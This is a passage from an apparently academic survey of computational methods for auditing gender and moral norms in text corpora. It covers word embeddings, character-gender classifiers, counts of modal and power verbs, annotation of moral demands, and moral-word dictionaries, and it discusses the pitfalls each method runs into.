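Differences between vectors carry meaning too. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". An auditor can use this to build a gender axis: subtract "man" from "woman", "he" from "she", "father" from "mother" and so on, then average the differences to get a single vector g. The gender score of a word with vector w is the cosine of the angle between the two:

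score(w) = (w · g) / (‖w‖ ‖g‖)

As an invented example, suppose each word has two numbers instead of 300. If "she" is (0.6, 0.8) and "he" is (−0.6, 0.8), their difference is (1.2, 0), so the axis runs along the first number, with positive scores on the female side. "Nurse" at (0.5, 0.87) then scores about 0.5, and "engineer" at (−0.4, 0.92) scores about −0.4. In real embeddings, Kozlowski and colleagues found "nurse" and "nanny" towards one end of such an axis and "engineer" and "lawyer" towards the other.

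Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, used distances instead. They averaged the vectors of a list of male words to get m, did the same with female words to get f, and computed for each occupation or adjective

bias(w) = ‖w − m‖ − ‖w − f‖

A positive number means the word is closer to the female words. The two measures are closely related, because expanding the squares gives ‖w − m‖² − ‖w − f‖² = 2w · (f − m) + ‖m‖² − ‖f‖², which is a projection onto the line from male to female plus a constant.

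Garg and colleagues took most of their evidence from nine embeddings that other researchers had trained on American English text, one per decade of the 20th century. To check the bias measurements, they compared them with census records of who did which job. In an embedding of Google News articles, the bias of an occupation explained 46% of the variation in a logarithmic measure of women's share of that occupation in 2015. Jobs with about as many women as men had no measurable bias. The relationship was stable over time, so a bias of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce that was about 12% women, whichever decade the text came from. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average bias of occupations moved towards zero as more women took them up.

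This agreement is impressive, but a norms audit needs to measure more than employment. Garg and colleagues also compared the embedding's bias with online workers' ratings of how strongly people associate each job with men or women. The ratings explained 66% of the variation in the bias, against 41% for the employment figures. When both were in the same regression, only the ratings remained significant. The embeddings therefore seem to follow people's expectations more closely than the work men and women actually do. This is stronger support for using embeddings in a norms audit than the census result.

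Adjectives are harder to interpret. The ten most closely associated with women in the 1910 text included "charming", "placid" and "delicate", and those for 1990 included "maternal", "caring" and "emotional". Across the full set of adjectives, the pattern of associations shifted most in the 1960s and 1970s, during the women's movement. But the 1950 list also contains "transparent", "colorless" and "tasteless", which seem to describe substances rather than people. The measure compares an adjective's distance from words for women with its distance from words for men, so an adjective that doesn't often describe women can still make the list if it is even further from the words for men.

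Kozlowski and colleagues used axes to study how gender and class are related. They built a class axis from pairs such as "rich" and "poor", and the angle between it and the gender axis shows how strongly a body of text links wealth with one gender. In American text from the 20th century, they found slow but persistent changes in this relationship. They also found subtle differences between the United States and Britain around 1900 in what marked a thing as feminine or upper-class. An auditor who finds that a corpus places "nurse" on the female side could use this method to check whether the corpus also associates nurses with low status.

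Pooling text can hide the most interesting differences, as Wevers (2019), in *Using Word Embeddings to Examine Gender Bias in Dutch Newspapers, 1950-1990*, found. Wevers trained 24 embeddings, one for each decade of each of six national newspapers, and measured the gender bias of about 12,500 job titles, plus lists of words for emotions, money, leisure and so on. With the newspapers combined there was little change over the period. Separately, they had moved in opposite directions:

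| Newspaper | Background | Direction of change across word categories |
|---|---|---|
| *NRC Handelsblad* | Liberal | 92% towards men |
| *Telegraaf* | Neutral, later conservative | 84% towards men |
| *Parool* | Liberal | 80% towards men |
| *Trouw* | Protestant | 72% towards women |
| *Vrije Volk* | Social-democratic | 72% towards women |
| *Volkskrant* | Catholic | 56% unchanged, most of the rest towards women |

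Women's share of employment in the Netherlands rose from 27.5% to almost 35% over the same period, yet job titles moved only slightly towards women. In all six newspapers, words about money moved towards men and words about sexuality towards women. The shift in words about sexuality is hard to interpret, because articles defending women's sexual freedom and articles treating women as sexual objects would both bring these words closer to words about women, and the embedding can't distinguish the two. Wevers also points out that embeddings miss grammar, such as whether a sentence is active or passive. "She appointed the mayor" and "The mayor appointed her" give the algorithm much the same context.

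Embeddings are therefore useful for presupposed expectations, weak for depicted norms, and nearly useless for telling a norm's defenders from its critics.

Word vectors are also unstable. Training usually starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same text give somewhat different vectors, and a few documents can greatly change a rare word's vector. Kozlowski and colleagues pilot a test of stability, which any audit should include. In a simple version, the auditor draws random samples of the documents with replacement, retrains on each one, say 20 times, and reports the range of scores. If "surgeon" gets −0.15 in one run and 0.05 in the next, the auditor can't tell which gender the word leans toward. Leaving out one word pair at a time when building the axis is also useful, because a result that depends on including "king" and "queen" may reflect royalty rather than gender.

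Names and words with double meanings cause errors that retraining won't reveal, because the same errors recur in every run. Garg and colleagues measured ethnic associations through surnames, and "smith" was the occupation most closely associated with white Americans. They removed it from their regressions, along with words such as "conductor" that can mean two jobs. Old newspapers also contain scanning errors, which Wevers reduced by keeping only words found in a Dutch dictionary. The same filter on a web corpus would delete slang, including words used by some of the people whose norms the auditor wants to measure.

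Garg and colleagues repeated their modern occupation check with an embedding trained on Common Crawl web pages, which is close to an audit of pretraining text. But no one appears to have published a study that trains embeddings on a particular language model's filtered pretraining data and uses them to compare the gender norms of its sources. Anyone who tries will have to work without dates. If pages from 1890 and 2020 shape the same vector, no single census is the right comparison, so current ratings of stereotypes would probably be a better check. The Dutch result also suggests training a separate embedding for each source, such as forums, encyclopaedia articles and news sites, because otherwise a shift towards women in one and towards men in another will cancel out.

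### Characters and what they do

To identify who appointed whom, researchers use a dependency parser, which marks the subject and object of each verb. In *Understanding Gender and Character Agency in the 19th Century Novel*, Jockers and Kirilloff (2016) collected pairs such as "he said" and "she walked" from novels, then trained a classifier that predicted the pronoun from the verb with 89% accuracy. So what men and women do in these novels follows strong conventions, which are about as close as counting can get to the norms the novels depict.

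A text can follow or break a gender convention without showing what its author thinks of it. For *From a distance 'You might mistake her for a man'* (2018), Kirilloff, Capuano and colleagues read some of the novels that the classifier had marked as outliers, including *Jane Eyre*. The characters behaved unconventionally, but the novelists varied in how openly they questioned the gender norms of the time. An auditor who treated every outlier as a protest against those norms would be wrong about some of them.

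*The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction* (Underwood, Bamman and Lee, 2018) is the largest study of this kind and covers a much longer period. It draws on 104,000 works of fiction, nearly all from between 1780 and 2007 and mostly from the HathiTrust Digital Library. It used BookNLP, a program that finds the names in a novel and groups those that belong to one person, such as "Elizabeth" and "Elizabeth Bennet". The program then collects four kinds of words for each character: verbs for what they do, verbs for what is done to them, adjectives that describe them and nouns for what they possess, as in "her spirits".

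The researchers then tested how easily a classifier could recover a character's gender from these words alone, after removing giveaways such as "girlhood" and "husband". The classifier was a logistic regression, which gives each word i a weight βᵢ and estimates

P(woman) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ)))

where xᵢ measures how much the character's description uses the word. For each decade they drew 800 men and 800 women at random, fitted a model to the 2,200 most common words in the group and tested it on characters it had not been fitted to. They did this 15 times per decade, for about 84,000 characters in all, and kept the median description at roughly 54 words.

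Random guessing would identify a character's gender correctly half the time. The classifier was right about 76% of the time for descriptions from the mid-19th century, but only about 66% for those from the early 21st. For comparison, when Underwood and colleagues tried to infer the author's gender from a single character's description, their median accuracy was 57.4%. In a few 21st-century samples, the character's gender was as hard to infer as the author's had been two centuries earlier.

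Writers in the early nineteenth century attached "heart", "mind" and "spirits" mainly to women. They described men as having houses and countries, and women as having chambers and apartments inside the house. These differences faded, which contributed to the decline, but others replaced them. In mid-twentieth-century fiction, women smiled and laughed, while men grinned, chuckled and constantly put things in their pockets. Few of these novelists can have believed that men ought to behave this way, so these conventions are presupposed or depicted norms. A reader could easily miss them in any one book.

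*On Classification with Large Language Models in Cultural Analytics* (Bamman, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes the reasoning behind such studies. Researchers take a classifier's high accuracy as a sign that a category is coherent, and falling accuracy as a sign that it is becoming less so. The inference is reasonable, but accuracy can fall for other reasons, which anyone using the method has to rule out.

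One is errors in the gender labels. Suppose the program mislabels a share e of characters, equally often for men and women and regardless of how the author describes them. A classifier that is truly right with probability a will then appear to be right with probability

a′ = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a stays at 0.76 while e rises from 0 to 0.2, the measured accuracy falls from 76% to about 66%, which matches the entire historical decline. Underwood and colleagues therefore checked BookNLP's labels by hand for 525 characters spread across the period. Its reliability dipped only in the eighteenth century, so label errors can't explain the later fall. Such errors tend to make differences look smaller. *The gender agency gap in fiction writing (1850 to 2010)* (Stuhler, 2024) measures who acts on whom in 87,531 works and estimates that mislabelled characters reduce the measured gap between men and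 women by about 0.8 percentage points.

Some characters never get a usable gender label. BookNLP misses people without names, such as "the footman", and may count Pip and Philip Pirrip as two people when they are the same character. Underwood and colleagues left out first-person narrators because "I" has no gender.

The falling share of women among authors can't account for the decline in accuracy. Women wrote about half of the fiction titles in 1850 and about a quarter in 1950. Characters in books by women were slightly harder to classify, by 2.5% on average, so the shift towards male authors should have raised accuracy over that century.

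Women's share of authorship does affect a simpler measure, the share of description that goes to women. This share was between a quarter and a third in books by men and much closer to half in books by women. If the shares were 30% and 48% and all books were the same length, a fall in women's share of authorship from 50% to 25% would lower the overall share of description from 39% to 34.5% without any author changing how they write. Underwood and colleagues found a decline within books by women too, so changing authorship doesn't fully explain why the share fell until about 1960. Men and women in fiction were becoming harder to tell apart over the same period, so an audit needs to measure both trends.

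In many languages, grammar can reveal a character's gender. In *Gender Bias in French Literature*, Vianne, Dupont and Barré (2023) tried a similar test on characters from a collection of 2,942 French novels. Adjectives alone predicted gender with 78% accuracy. But French adjectives often have different masculine and feminine endings ("heureux" and "heureuse" both mean "happy"), and when the researchers reduced each adjective to its dictionary form, accuracy fell to 60%. Adding verbs brought it to 61%. Words in multilingual corpora need to be reduced to their dictionary forms before anyone compares languages, or French will look more sexist than English because of its gendered endings.

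### Two categories, and whose stereotypes

All these methods sort people into men and women, and some people in the text don't fit. Vianne and colleagues labelled 1,000 main characters by hand, then removed the 9% with too few clues to their gender and the 6% that were groups before training. Mandell (2019), in *Gender and Cultural Analytics*, objects more broadly that researchers who start with two fixed categories and look for differences will find some, and may then present a convention of the period as a fact about men and women. Mandell gives the example of a scholar who tried to identify the gender of anonymous novelists with word lists from two earlier studies. Neither list worked, so the scholar made a new one from the novels at hand. *Gendered Pronouns in Early 20th Century Fiction* (2026) describes a similar failure to repeat a well-known result about men's and women's prose on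 a small set of novels.

Both cases are about authors, but the lesson also applies to audits. A list of "feminine" words from Victorian novels may measure something else on a parenting forum. Auditors should derive their word lists from the corpus they are studying and test them on held-out text. Mandell doesn't recommend giving up on counting, and praises work that treats gender as something that changes. Underwood and colleagues, for instance, also compared classifiers trained on books by men with ones trained on books by women. The predictions of the two groups of classifiers correlated at 0.55. The correlation was 0.67 between classifiers trained on different samples of men's books, and 0.59 between those trained on different samples of women's books. Male and female authors shared many conventions but disagreed on some. Women used words such as "conscience" and "busy" for female characters,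 while men used them for male characters.

### Characters on the web

No one seems to have run a character study on a pretraining corpus. The tools would need a lot of adapting. BookNLP is designed for novels, in which a named person recurs for hundreds of pages, whereas a web page may describe someone in a single sentence. Leaving out first-person narrators is tolerable for fiction but would remove most of the people in forum posts and reviews. The program would also have to track a person through a thread where six people use "he" for different men, and recognise when "they" means one person. Hand-checking its output for a few hundred people described in each source would show how often it fails.

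The design transfers quite well. Without dates, the auditor can compare sources instead of decades, for example self-published fiction with news reports and advice columns. The auditor would draw equal numbers of men and women from each source and keep the descriptions equally long. If the labels are equally reliable and the classifier does much better on one source, that source probably follows stronger gender conventions. But the author's gender will usually be unknown, so the auditor can't tell whether a difference between two sites comes from their conventions or from who writes there. Historians with dated novels have more options, including tuning a language model on the fiction of each decade.

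The classifier treats "commanded" and "obeyed" as unrelated words, so even a perfect one could show that husbands and wives behave differently without showing which of them obeys the other.

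## Measuring authority and obligation in text

In "A wife must obey her husband", "must" marks a duty and "obey" ranks the wife below her husband. An auditor can count each kind of word separately, or look for the whole demand, including who makes it, whom it addresses and what value is used to justify it. Researchers developed these methods on films, newspapers, books and the output of language models, so they need some adaptation for a pretraining corpus.

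### Counting words of obligation

Linguists call "must", "should" and "ought" modals. The simplest measure is their rate per 10,000 words:

rate = 10,000 × matches / words

Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026), in *The Deontic Gap*, counted seven phrases that express obligation: "must", "ought to", "need to", "has to", "have to", "had to" and "should". ("Deontic" means "to do with duty".) They kept a separate list of negatives, such as "must not" and "can't". Such lists miss many statements of obligation, including "Thou shalt not steal" and "Obey your husband". An auditor whose corpus includes sermons or old laws should at least add "shall", "shalt", "duty" and "obliged to".

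Many of the matches for words like "must" do not express duty. "He must be home by ten" is probably a rule, while "He must be home, because the lights are on" is a guess about where he is. Linguists call the second use epistemic because it concerns what is likely or known. *The Possible, the Plausible, and the Desirable* (2021) describes the usual three-way scheme, which also has a class for ability and circumstance, as in "She can swim".

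Grammar sometimes shows whether "must" expresses a guess or an obligation. "Must have" followed by a past participle, as in "She must have left", nearly always expresses a guess, but "must be" can express either. Scientific prose needs further categories. *MIST* (2022), a collection of labelled modals from scientific papers, has separate labels for inference, speculation, duty and "rhetorical" uses that are mere convention. Classifiers can sort modals by meaning, but *Multilingual Modal Sense Classification using a Convolutional Neural Network* (2016) cites earlier work in which a classifier trained on some genres did badly on others, so a person should check a sample from each genre.

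Auditors can also use the check to correct the raw rates. Suppose "must" occurs 20 times per 10,000 words in both sermons and detective stories. If readers find that it expresses a duty in 80% of the matches in the sermons and 35% of those in the detective stories, the corrected rates are 16 and 7 per 10,000 words.

Using a language model to label obligations in text is risky. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, added modals to everyday sentences that carried no real obligation. GPT-4o classed 2% of the sentences as deontic without the modals and 98% with them. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), people's average rating rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90. For sentences that described obligations without a modal, people gave an average of 3.11 and GPT-4o gave 0.30. An auditor using GPT-4o would more or less be counting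 the word "must", at greater expense, and would miss the duties that writers take for granted. Newer models may do better, and Park and colleagues reduced the bias by showing the models worked examples with reasoning. Any labeller should have to pass a test on pairs of sentences that differ only in the modal.

### Matching genres, and the deontic gap

Genre has a large effect on these rates. The table shows how many times per 10,000 words people and models used the seven phrases in four kinds of text that Hart and colleagues studied. The model text came from GPT-4o, except for the answers to questions, which came from earlier versions of ChatGPT.

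| Kind of text | Human writers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Narratives based on *New York Times* articles | 13.5 | 9.9 |
| Answers to questions | 29.2 | 21.8 |
| Short stories | 25.7 | 7.6 |
| School essays | 52.9 | 25.3 |

Going by the human rates, a corpus with 80% news narratives and 20% school essays would have a rate of 21.4. With the proportions reversed, the rate would be 45.0, though no writer had become any more insistent on duty. To compare two corpora fairly, an auditor calculates the rate for each genre g and then averages with the same weights for both:

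adjusted rate = Σ w(g) × rate(g)

Hart and colleagues matched their stories more closely, giving the models the same 150 prompts that human writers on Reddit had used. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the phrases 9.7 times per 10,000 words, close to GPT-4o's 7.6 and far below the human 25.7. In a separate set of responses to requests for personal advice and moral judgements, people averaged 47.9 and 51.0, while eleven models ranged from 13.0 to 33.5.

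A minority of human stories full of "have to" and "should" account for most of the difference in the averages. The human story had the higher rate in only 54.7% of the pairs with GPT-4o, and many of the other pairs were ties at zero. A minority of documents could also drive the average in a corpus, so an auditor should report how the rate varies between documents as well as its average.

A general difference in vocabulary is unlikely to explain why GPT-4o uses the seven modals less than people do. Hart and colleagues took the 300 most frequent words in three sets of matched texts and divided GPT-4o's rate for each word by the human rate. The typical ratio for the modals fell at the 3.7th percentile, so GPT-4o underused them more than about 96% of common words. The gap could still arise because people write less formally than the models. In the news narratives and answers, people used "can't"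 4.9 times per 10,000 words and the models 0.9 times, and "can't" usually has little to do with duty. The models used the more formal "must" slightly more than people did in those texts (3.4 against 2.5), though less in fiction.

Hart and colleagues also compared these rates with those in Google Books for each year from 1920 to 2022. GPT-4o's stories were closest to 1979 and the human stories to 2011. But GPT-4o's news narratives also matched 1979, despite a higher rate than its stories, and ChatGPT's answers also came out near 2011, despite a lower rate than the human stories. When quite different rates match the same year, they probably lie near the edge of the Google Books range or outside it, so the years are weak evidence of period style. Hart and colleagues warn against reading the years literally. They conclude that the models' rates resemble those of formal published prose, while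 people writing informally use more modals than books do.

Hart and colleagues attribute the gap to the models having learned from mostly formal text. The study can't establish this, because it compares the output of finished assistants with human writing and doesn't measure a training corpus. Post-training could also have made the models less insistent, and Hart and colleagues leave open how much each cause contributes. Eleven models share the gap, but they probably have similar post-training as well as similar pretraining text, so this doesn't show which cause is responsible. If models reproduce the habits of books, they should also come closest to human rates for phrases that have become more common in books, but the study found a negative correlation (−0.31) across the seven phrases.

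An open model such as Olmo 3 would allow a better test. An auditor could measure the rate of "have to" in fiction from the pretraining corpus, in stories by the base model, and in stories by the post-trained model. If the first two rates are similar and the third is much lower, post-training is the more likely cause.

### Verbs that rank people

Counting modals shows how often a text mentions duty, but not who owes it to whom. Verbs often contain that information. In "He implored the tribunal to show mercy", the man has less power than the tribunal, and changing "implored" to "demanded" puts him above it. *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (Sap, Prasetio and colleagues, 2017), the source of this example, provides a list of verbs with two kinds of label. *Power* records whether a verb ranks the person who acts (the agent) above or below the person acted on (the theme).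 *Agency* records whether the agent seems decisive and in control, so "waited" has low agency.

*Riveter* (2023) is software that applies such lists to any text. It identifies which names and pronouns refer to the same person, finds the agent and theme of each verb, and looks the verb up. A verb that ranks the agent higher gives the agent +1 and the theme −1, a verb that ranks the theme higher does the reverse, and a neutral verb gives both 0. An invented example is "Edith implored her husband to relent, but he dominated her, and years later she rescued him."

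| Verb | Agent | Theme | Edith's power | Husband's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| implored | Edith | husband | −1 | +1 |
| dominated | husband | Edith | −1 | +1 |
| rescued | Edith | husband | +1 | −1 |
| Average | | | −0.33 | +0.33 |

If the sentence continued with "She waited", Edith's agency score would fall, but her power score wouldn't change because "waited" doesn't involve a second person.

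Scores need a baseline because most verbs rank the agent above the theme. In the list by Sap and colleagues, 72.8% of verbs do so and only 13.5% rank the theme higher. Someone who is the agent of verbs drawn evenly from the list would therefore score 0.728 − 0.135, or about 0.59. A score of 0.5 for husbands as agents would be slightly below this baseline, so an auditor should compare husbands with wives in the same grammatical role and report separately how often each is the agent.

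The labels are rough. Three online workers judged each verb with placeholders ("X rescued Y") so that gender wouldn't influence their answers. Their agreement was 0.34 for power and 0.27 for agency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They rarely gave opposite answers, but they often disagreed about whether a verb was neutral, which accounted for most of the disagreements. Averages over thousands of verbs are therefore more trustworthy than the score of any one sentence.

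Sap and colleagues tested the list on 772 film scripts with about 21,000 characters. They used logistic regression to relate each character's scores to gender, controlling for the amount of text. In the descriptions of action, a character one standard deviation higher in high-agency verbs had 61% lower odds of being a woman. For verbs that rank the agent higher, the odds were 37% lower. But women were not significantly more likely than men to be the agents of deferential verbs such as "implore". A single power score would hide this difference between the two kinds of power verb.

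Later researchers tried to account for context, since pushing a rival implies something different from pushing a pram. *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019) adjusts a verb's scores to the sentence it appears in, then transfers them to the people involved. *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020) uses human labels for 300 verbs in English, Spanish and Russian, each shown in three full newspaper sentences. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) applies power and agency frames to Wikipedia's articles on wars. Developers commonly train on Wikipedia, so this comes close to an audit of one part of a corpus.

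Commands in dialogue, such as "Sit down", are harder to detect because they have no stated agent or modal, yet they are among the plainest signs of authority. Sap and colleagues counted imperatives separately and found more of them in men's lines. *The Shape of Power* (2026) takes a more direct approach by having people and models label the power relations between speakers in film dialogue.

Verb scores also don't measure the writer's attitude. The sermon, villain, historian and joke examples from the opening section all contain "a wife must obey her husband", and a verb list scores the wife −1 in each.

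### Who demands what of whom

To find out whether a text actually calls for obedience, an auditor needs to identify the demand. Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *The Moralization Corpus*, did this for German texts. They define a moralization as an argument that uses a moral value to support a demand, and they label three parts of it:

- The value, which they classify by moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, plus liberty).
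- The demand, which may be explicit or implicit. One example complains that women's pay still lags behind men's, although Germany's constitution guarantees equality. It contains no "should", so the annotators write out the demand that women should be paid equally.
- The people or institutions involved, with their roles: who makes the demand, whom it addresses, who would benefit and who would lose out.

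In the sermon, the value is authority, the demand is that wives obey, the preacher makes the demand, and wives are its addressees. The historian's sentence gets no labels, because the historian reports a belief without demanding anything. The villain is harder to label, because Sir Jasper makes a demand that the novelist may well oppose. Becker and colleagues used no fiction, so an auditor who applies their scheme to novels should add a label for whether the author seems to agree with the demand.

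Annotators read 11,503 passages containing words from a 3,000-word dictionary of terms that often signal morality. They labeled 21.2% of the passages as moralizations, ranging from 36.1% in parliamentary debates to 5.5% in non-fiction books. The true share is probably higher, since a second, closer reading of the test portion helped raise its share to 45%, against 18% elsewhere. Even there, more than half of the passages made no moral demand, so counting moral words is a poor substitute for counting moral demands.

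Nearly half of the demands (47%) were implicit. In a smaller set that people and models classified the same way, 71% of moralizations contained a modal verb, compared with 22% of the other passages. Modals are therefore a useful clue, but searching for them would miss more than a quarter of the moralizations even among these clear cases.

Individuals typically made the demands, institutions were usually the addressees, and social groups benefited. Authority accounted for just 3% of the values. A text can contain many demands without mentioning authority as a value, so an auditor who searched only for words like "authority" and "obedience" would underestimate how common demands are. The labels also don't record which authority a speaker appeals to, such as scripture or science, and this can differ between left- and right-leaning documents.

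The scheme takes a lot of work to apply. Two trained readers agreed fairly well on whether a passage was a moralization (0.71, on a scale like the one above), but results varied with the type of reader. In a test of 150 passages, students found moralizations in 23–24%, experts in 38% on average and language models in 59%. Switching from student readers to a model could therefore more than double the apparent amount of moralizing in the same corpus.

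### Reading the hits

Becker and colleagues examined the passages that models had wrongly marked as moralizations and found that many used words such as "duty" or "wrong" neutrally or inside quotations. Other passages were too short to judge or could reasonably be labeled either way. With irony, models tended to make the opposite error and miss the implied demand. A modal count treats an ironic "must" as a sincere one, so irony can raise the modal count while lowering the number of moralizations a model finds in the same corpus.

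Legal and administrative text is likely to be a bigger problem on the web. "You must be 18 to enter" and "Users must accept the terms" are real obligations, and companies repeat them across millions of pages. Whether they count as false hits depends on the audit. They are irrelevant to a study of marriage but relevant to a study of who gives orders to whom, as examples of companies instructing customers. Comparing the full count with one that includes each repeated sentence only once shows how much of the total comes from repetition.

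Reading the text can also reveal errors that all skew scores in the same direction. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) checked agency scores for gay people in newspaper paragraphs and found no mistakes among the low scores in its sample, but several among the high ones. In one, the program attributed the high-agency verb "violate" to people when its subject was "homosexual relationships". Such errors raise the average, and a larger sample won't remove them. *Riveter* can make a similar error by treating "her eyes" as a reference to the woman herself.

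A spot check should therefore use random matches from each source, with the surrounding paragraph, and two readers who don't know what result the auditor expects. Suppose they read 200 matches for "must" from a set of web pages and sort them like this:

| What the match turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| Boilerplate | 90 |
| A guess about what is likely | 30 |
| A quoted or reported duty | 20 |
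| A duty the writer asserts | 60 |

Asserted duties make up 30% of the matches, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 36%. If the raw rate is 20 matches per 10,000 words, asserted duties occur about 6 times per 10,000 words, and probably between 4.7 and 7.3. The readers should also record where they disagree, especially about irony, so that the auditor can recalculate the result under each reading.

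### How strict are the norms?

In *The loosening of American culture over 200 years*, Jackson, Gelfand and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how strict a culture is from its vocabulary. They compared "tight" words, which suggest strong rules, with "loose" words, which suggest freedom from them. They started with eight words of each kind and used word embeddings trained on Google News to find 50 related words for each set. The results included "compel" and "forbid" but also irrelevant phrases such as "younger sea lions", so a colleague who didn't know the hypothesis picked out the sensible ones. The final lists had 20 words each.

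Jackson and colleagues then tracked these words in Google Books from 1800 to 2000. Tight words such as "restrain" and "comply" became rarer and loose words such as "allow" and "choose" more common, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD-Led Study Reveals Upsides & Downsides to the “Loosening” of America* (2019). To check that the index reflected real norms, they compared it with religious belief, laws passed by Congress, Supreme Court cases, executions and swearing on television. Four of these five measures correlated with the index as expected. Years with looser language also had more patents and household debt, among other things, which Jackson and colleagues interpreted as a trade-off between creativity and order.

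Koplenig and Wolfer (2022), in *Both the validity of the cultural tightness index and the association … are spurious*, showed that these correlations are almost worthless as evidence. The measure that Jackson and colleagues used, Kendall's τ, looks at every pair of years and asks whether two series moved in the same direction. If C pairs agree and D pairs disagree, and there are no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

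If two series both fall steadily, they rank every pair of years the same way, so their τ is 1 whatever they measure. The tightness index falls almost steadily, and its median correlation with landline telephone subscriptions across 115 countries and regions was −0.96. Koplenig and Wolfer also generated random series that had trends or in which each year's value depended strongly on the last, and the index correlated significantly with at least 88% of them. When they used models that account for this dependence, only one of the five checks remained significant, and none of the eight links to creativity and order did.

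The vocabulary did change, and Koplenig and Wolfer take no position on whether American norms loosened. Jackson and colleagues themselves mention other possible reasons for the change, including literary fashion and the growing share of scientific books. A sensible first check for text labeled by date is to compare year-to-year changes instead of levels, which removes a steady trend.

An auditor of an undated web corpus would avoid the problem of trends by comparing sources instead of years, but would still count words used in senses unrelated to social norms. Software manuals "allow" users to "choose" settings, and paint "prevents" rust. Some matches even raise the wrong score. "Her husband allows her to work" adds to the looseness score, although it implies that he could forbid it.

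## Measuring moral change in dated text

A sermon from 1850 on a wife's duty to obey and a 2015 column on sharing the housework can end up in the same pretraining corpus, often without dates. The norms in that corpus may contradict each other because they come from different periods, and one score for the whole corpus would hide the disagreement. Scholars who study moral change usually work with dated books, which let them follow a judgement from decade to decade. Some count moral words, while others use word embeddings to measure how close moral words are to a concept such as slavery. An auditor of web text can use both methods, but first has to work out when each text was written.

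### Lists of moral words

Many of these studies use moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each foundation has virtues and vices, so authority covers both obedience and rebellion. In 2009 the psychologists Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek published a dictionary of words for each foundation. Six researchers listed all the words they associated with each one, then deleted those with only a distant connection or a mainly non-moral meaning, such as "just". The first version has about 32 words per foundation. A 2019 revision averages about 210 per list, according to *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2024).

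Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019), in *Twentieth century morality*, followed 304 terms from the first dictionary through English-language Google Books from 1900 to 2007. In a plain total, a common word such as "good" would swamp a rare one such as "righteous". They therefore expressed each term's frequency f in year t as a percentage of its own peak:

score(t) = 100 × f(t) / max f

They then averaged the scores in each list. For example, if "duty" fell from a peak of 40 uses per million words to 30, and "obey" from a peak of 8 to 4, their scores would be 75 and 50, and the average would be 62.5.

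| List | Change from 1900 to 2007 |
|---|---|
| General morality ("good", "evil", "wrong") | Steep fall until about 1980, then a steep rise |
| Care | Gentle fall until about 1960, steep rise from about 1980 |
| Fairness | Fairly flat, falling from the late 1970s |
| Loyalty | Steady rise |
| Authority | Fall until about 1950, sharp rise to the late 1960s, sharp fall |
| Purity | Steep fall until about 1980, then a rise |

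The late-1960s peak in authority words was especially marked for vice words, such as those beginning with "disobe", "dissent" and "rebel". The peak does not necessarily mean that obedience revived, because the count measures how much authors wrote about authority, whichever side they took.

Wheeler and colleagues also split each list at random and checked whether the two halves rose and fell together. Five lists passed easily, scoring 0.90 or more. The fairness list scored −0.82. When one half of its words became more common, the other half tended to become rarer, so the average describes neither half. The test takes minutes, and an auditor should run it on any word list before interpreting a trend.

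Using a different dictionary and a different way of counting can change the result. *The impact of terrorist attacks on cultural values as expressed in books* (Hart, Chiu and Epstein, 2024) used the revised dictionary and found that moral language generally increased over the 20th century. It followed a procedure from *Guideline for improving the reliability of Google Ngram studies* (Younes and Reips, 2019), which converts each word's frequency to a z-score (the distance from the word's own mean in standard deviations) and averages these scores. The procedure then subtracts the average z-score of very common words such as "the", in case a growing vocabulary is making every word rarer.

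The two results don't directly contradict each other, since Wheeler and colleagues found the steepest falls in general moral words and purity words. But the revised dictionary lists "supervisor" and "presidential" as authority virtues, and "organization" and "group" as loyalty virtues. The growth of large offices could make all four words more common without making anyone more loyal or obedient. In American books, the authority virtues and vices also rose together, with a correlation of 0.96, so the increase is weak evidence that authors favoured obedience.

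### Classifying a concept decade by decade

Counts of moral words also don't show what authors applied them to. Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, start from a concept and estimate its moral standing in each decade. Their method has four steps:

1. Get a word embedding for each decade. They used existing ones for Google Books (850 billion words, 1800–1999) and the Corpus of Historical American English, or COHA (410 million words, 1810–2009).
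2. Choose seed words, which serve as labelled examples. The moral foundations dictionary supplies virtues and vices for each foundation, making ten categories. For morally irrelevant seeds, they took words that people had rated as neither pleasant nor unpleasant.
3. Average the vectors of the seeds in each class c to get a central point, m(c).
4. Measure how far the concept's vector q is from each central point, and turn the distances into probabilities:

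p(c | q) = exp(−‖q − m(c)‖) / Σₖ exp(−‖q − m(k)‖)

The formula gives probabilities at three levels: whether a word is morally relevant, whether it is a virtue or a vice, and which of the ten categories it belongs to. If "slavery" is 1.0 from the centre of the virtues and 1.2 from the centre of the vices in one decade, its probability of being a virtue is e^−1.0 / (e^−1.0 + e^−1.2), or 0.55. If the distances in a later decade are 1.3 and 0.9, the probability falls to 0.40.

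Embeddings trained separately have arbitrary orientations, so researchers rotate each decade's vectors to line up with the others. Rotation doesn't change distances within a decade, so it matters only when an auditor compares vectors across decades. An auditor who uses seeds from the 1850s can see whether writers of that decade used "slavery" as they used their own words for vice. Ramezani and colleagues instead fixed the central points at their 1990s positions, which measures how close an old word was to the moral vocabulary of the 1990s.

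In Google Books, "slavery" starts on the border between virtue and vice in the early 1800s and moves towards vice over the next two centuries, with a drop around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War. "Democracy" moves from vice to virtue, and fairness becomes its main category. The early position of "slavery" could reflect fierce disagreement rather than indifference, because its vector blends the words of slaveholders with those of abolitionists.

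To validate the method, Xie and colleagues removed one seed word at a time and tested whether the remaining seeds classified the removed word correctly. The table gives the accuracy for the 1990s.

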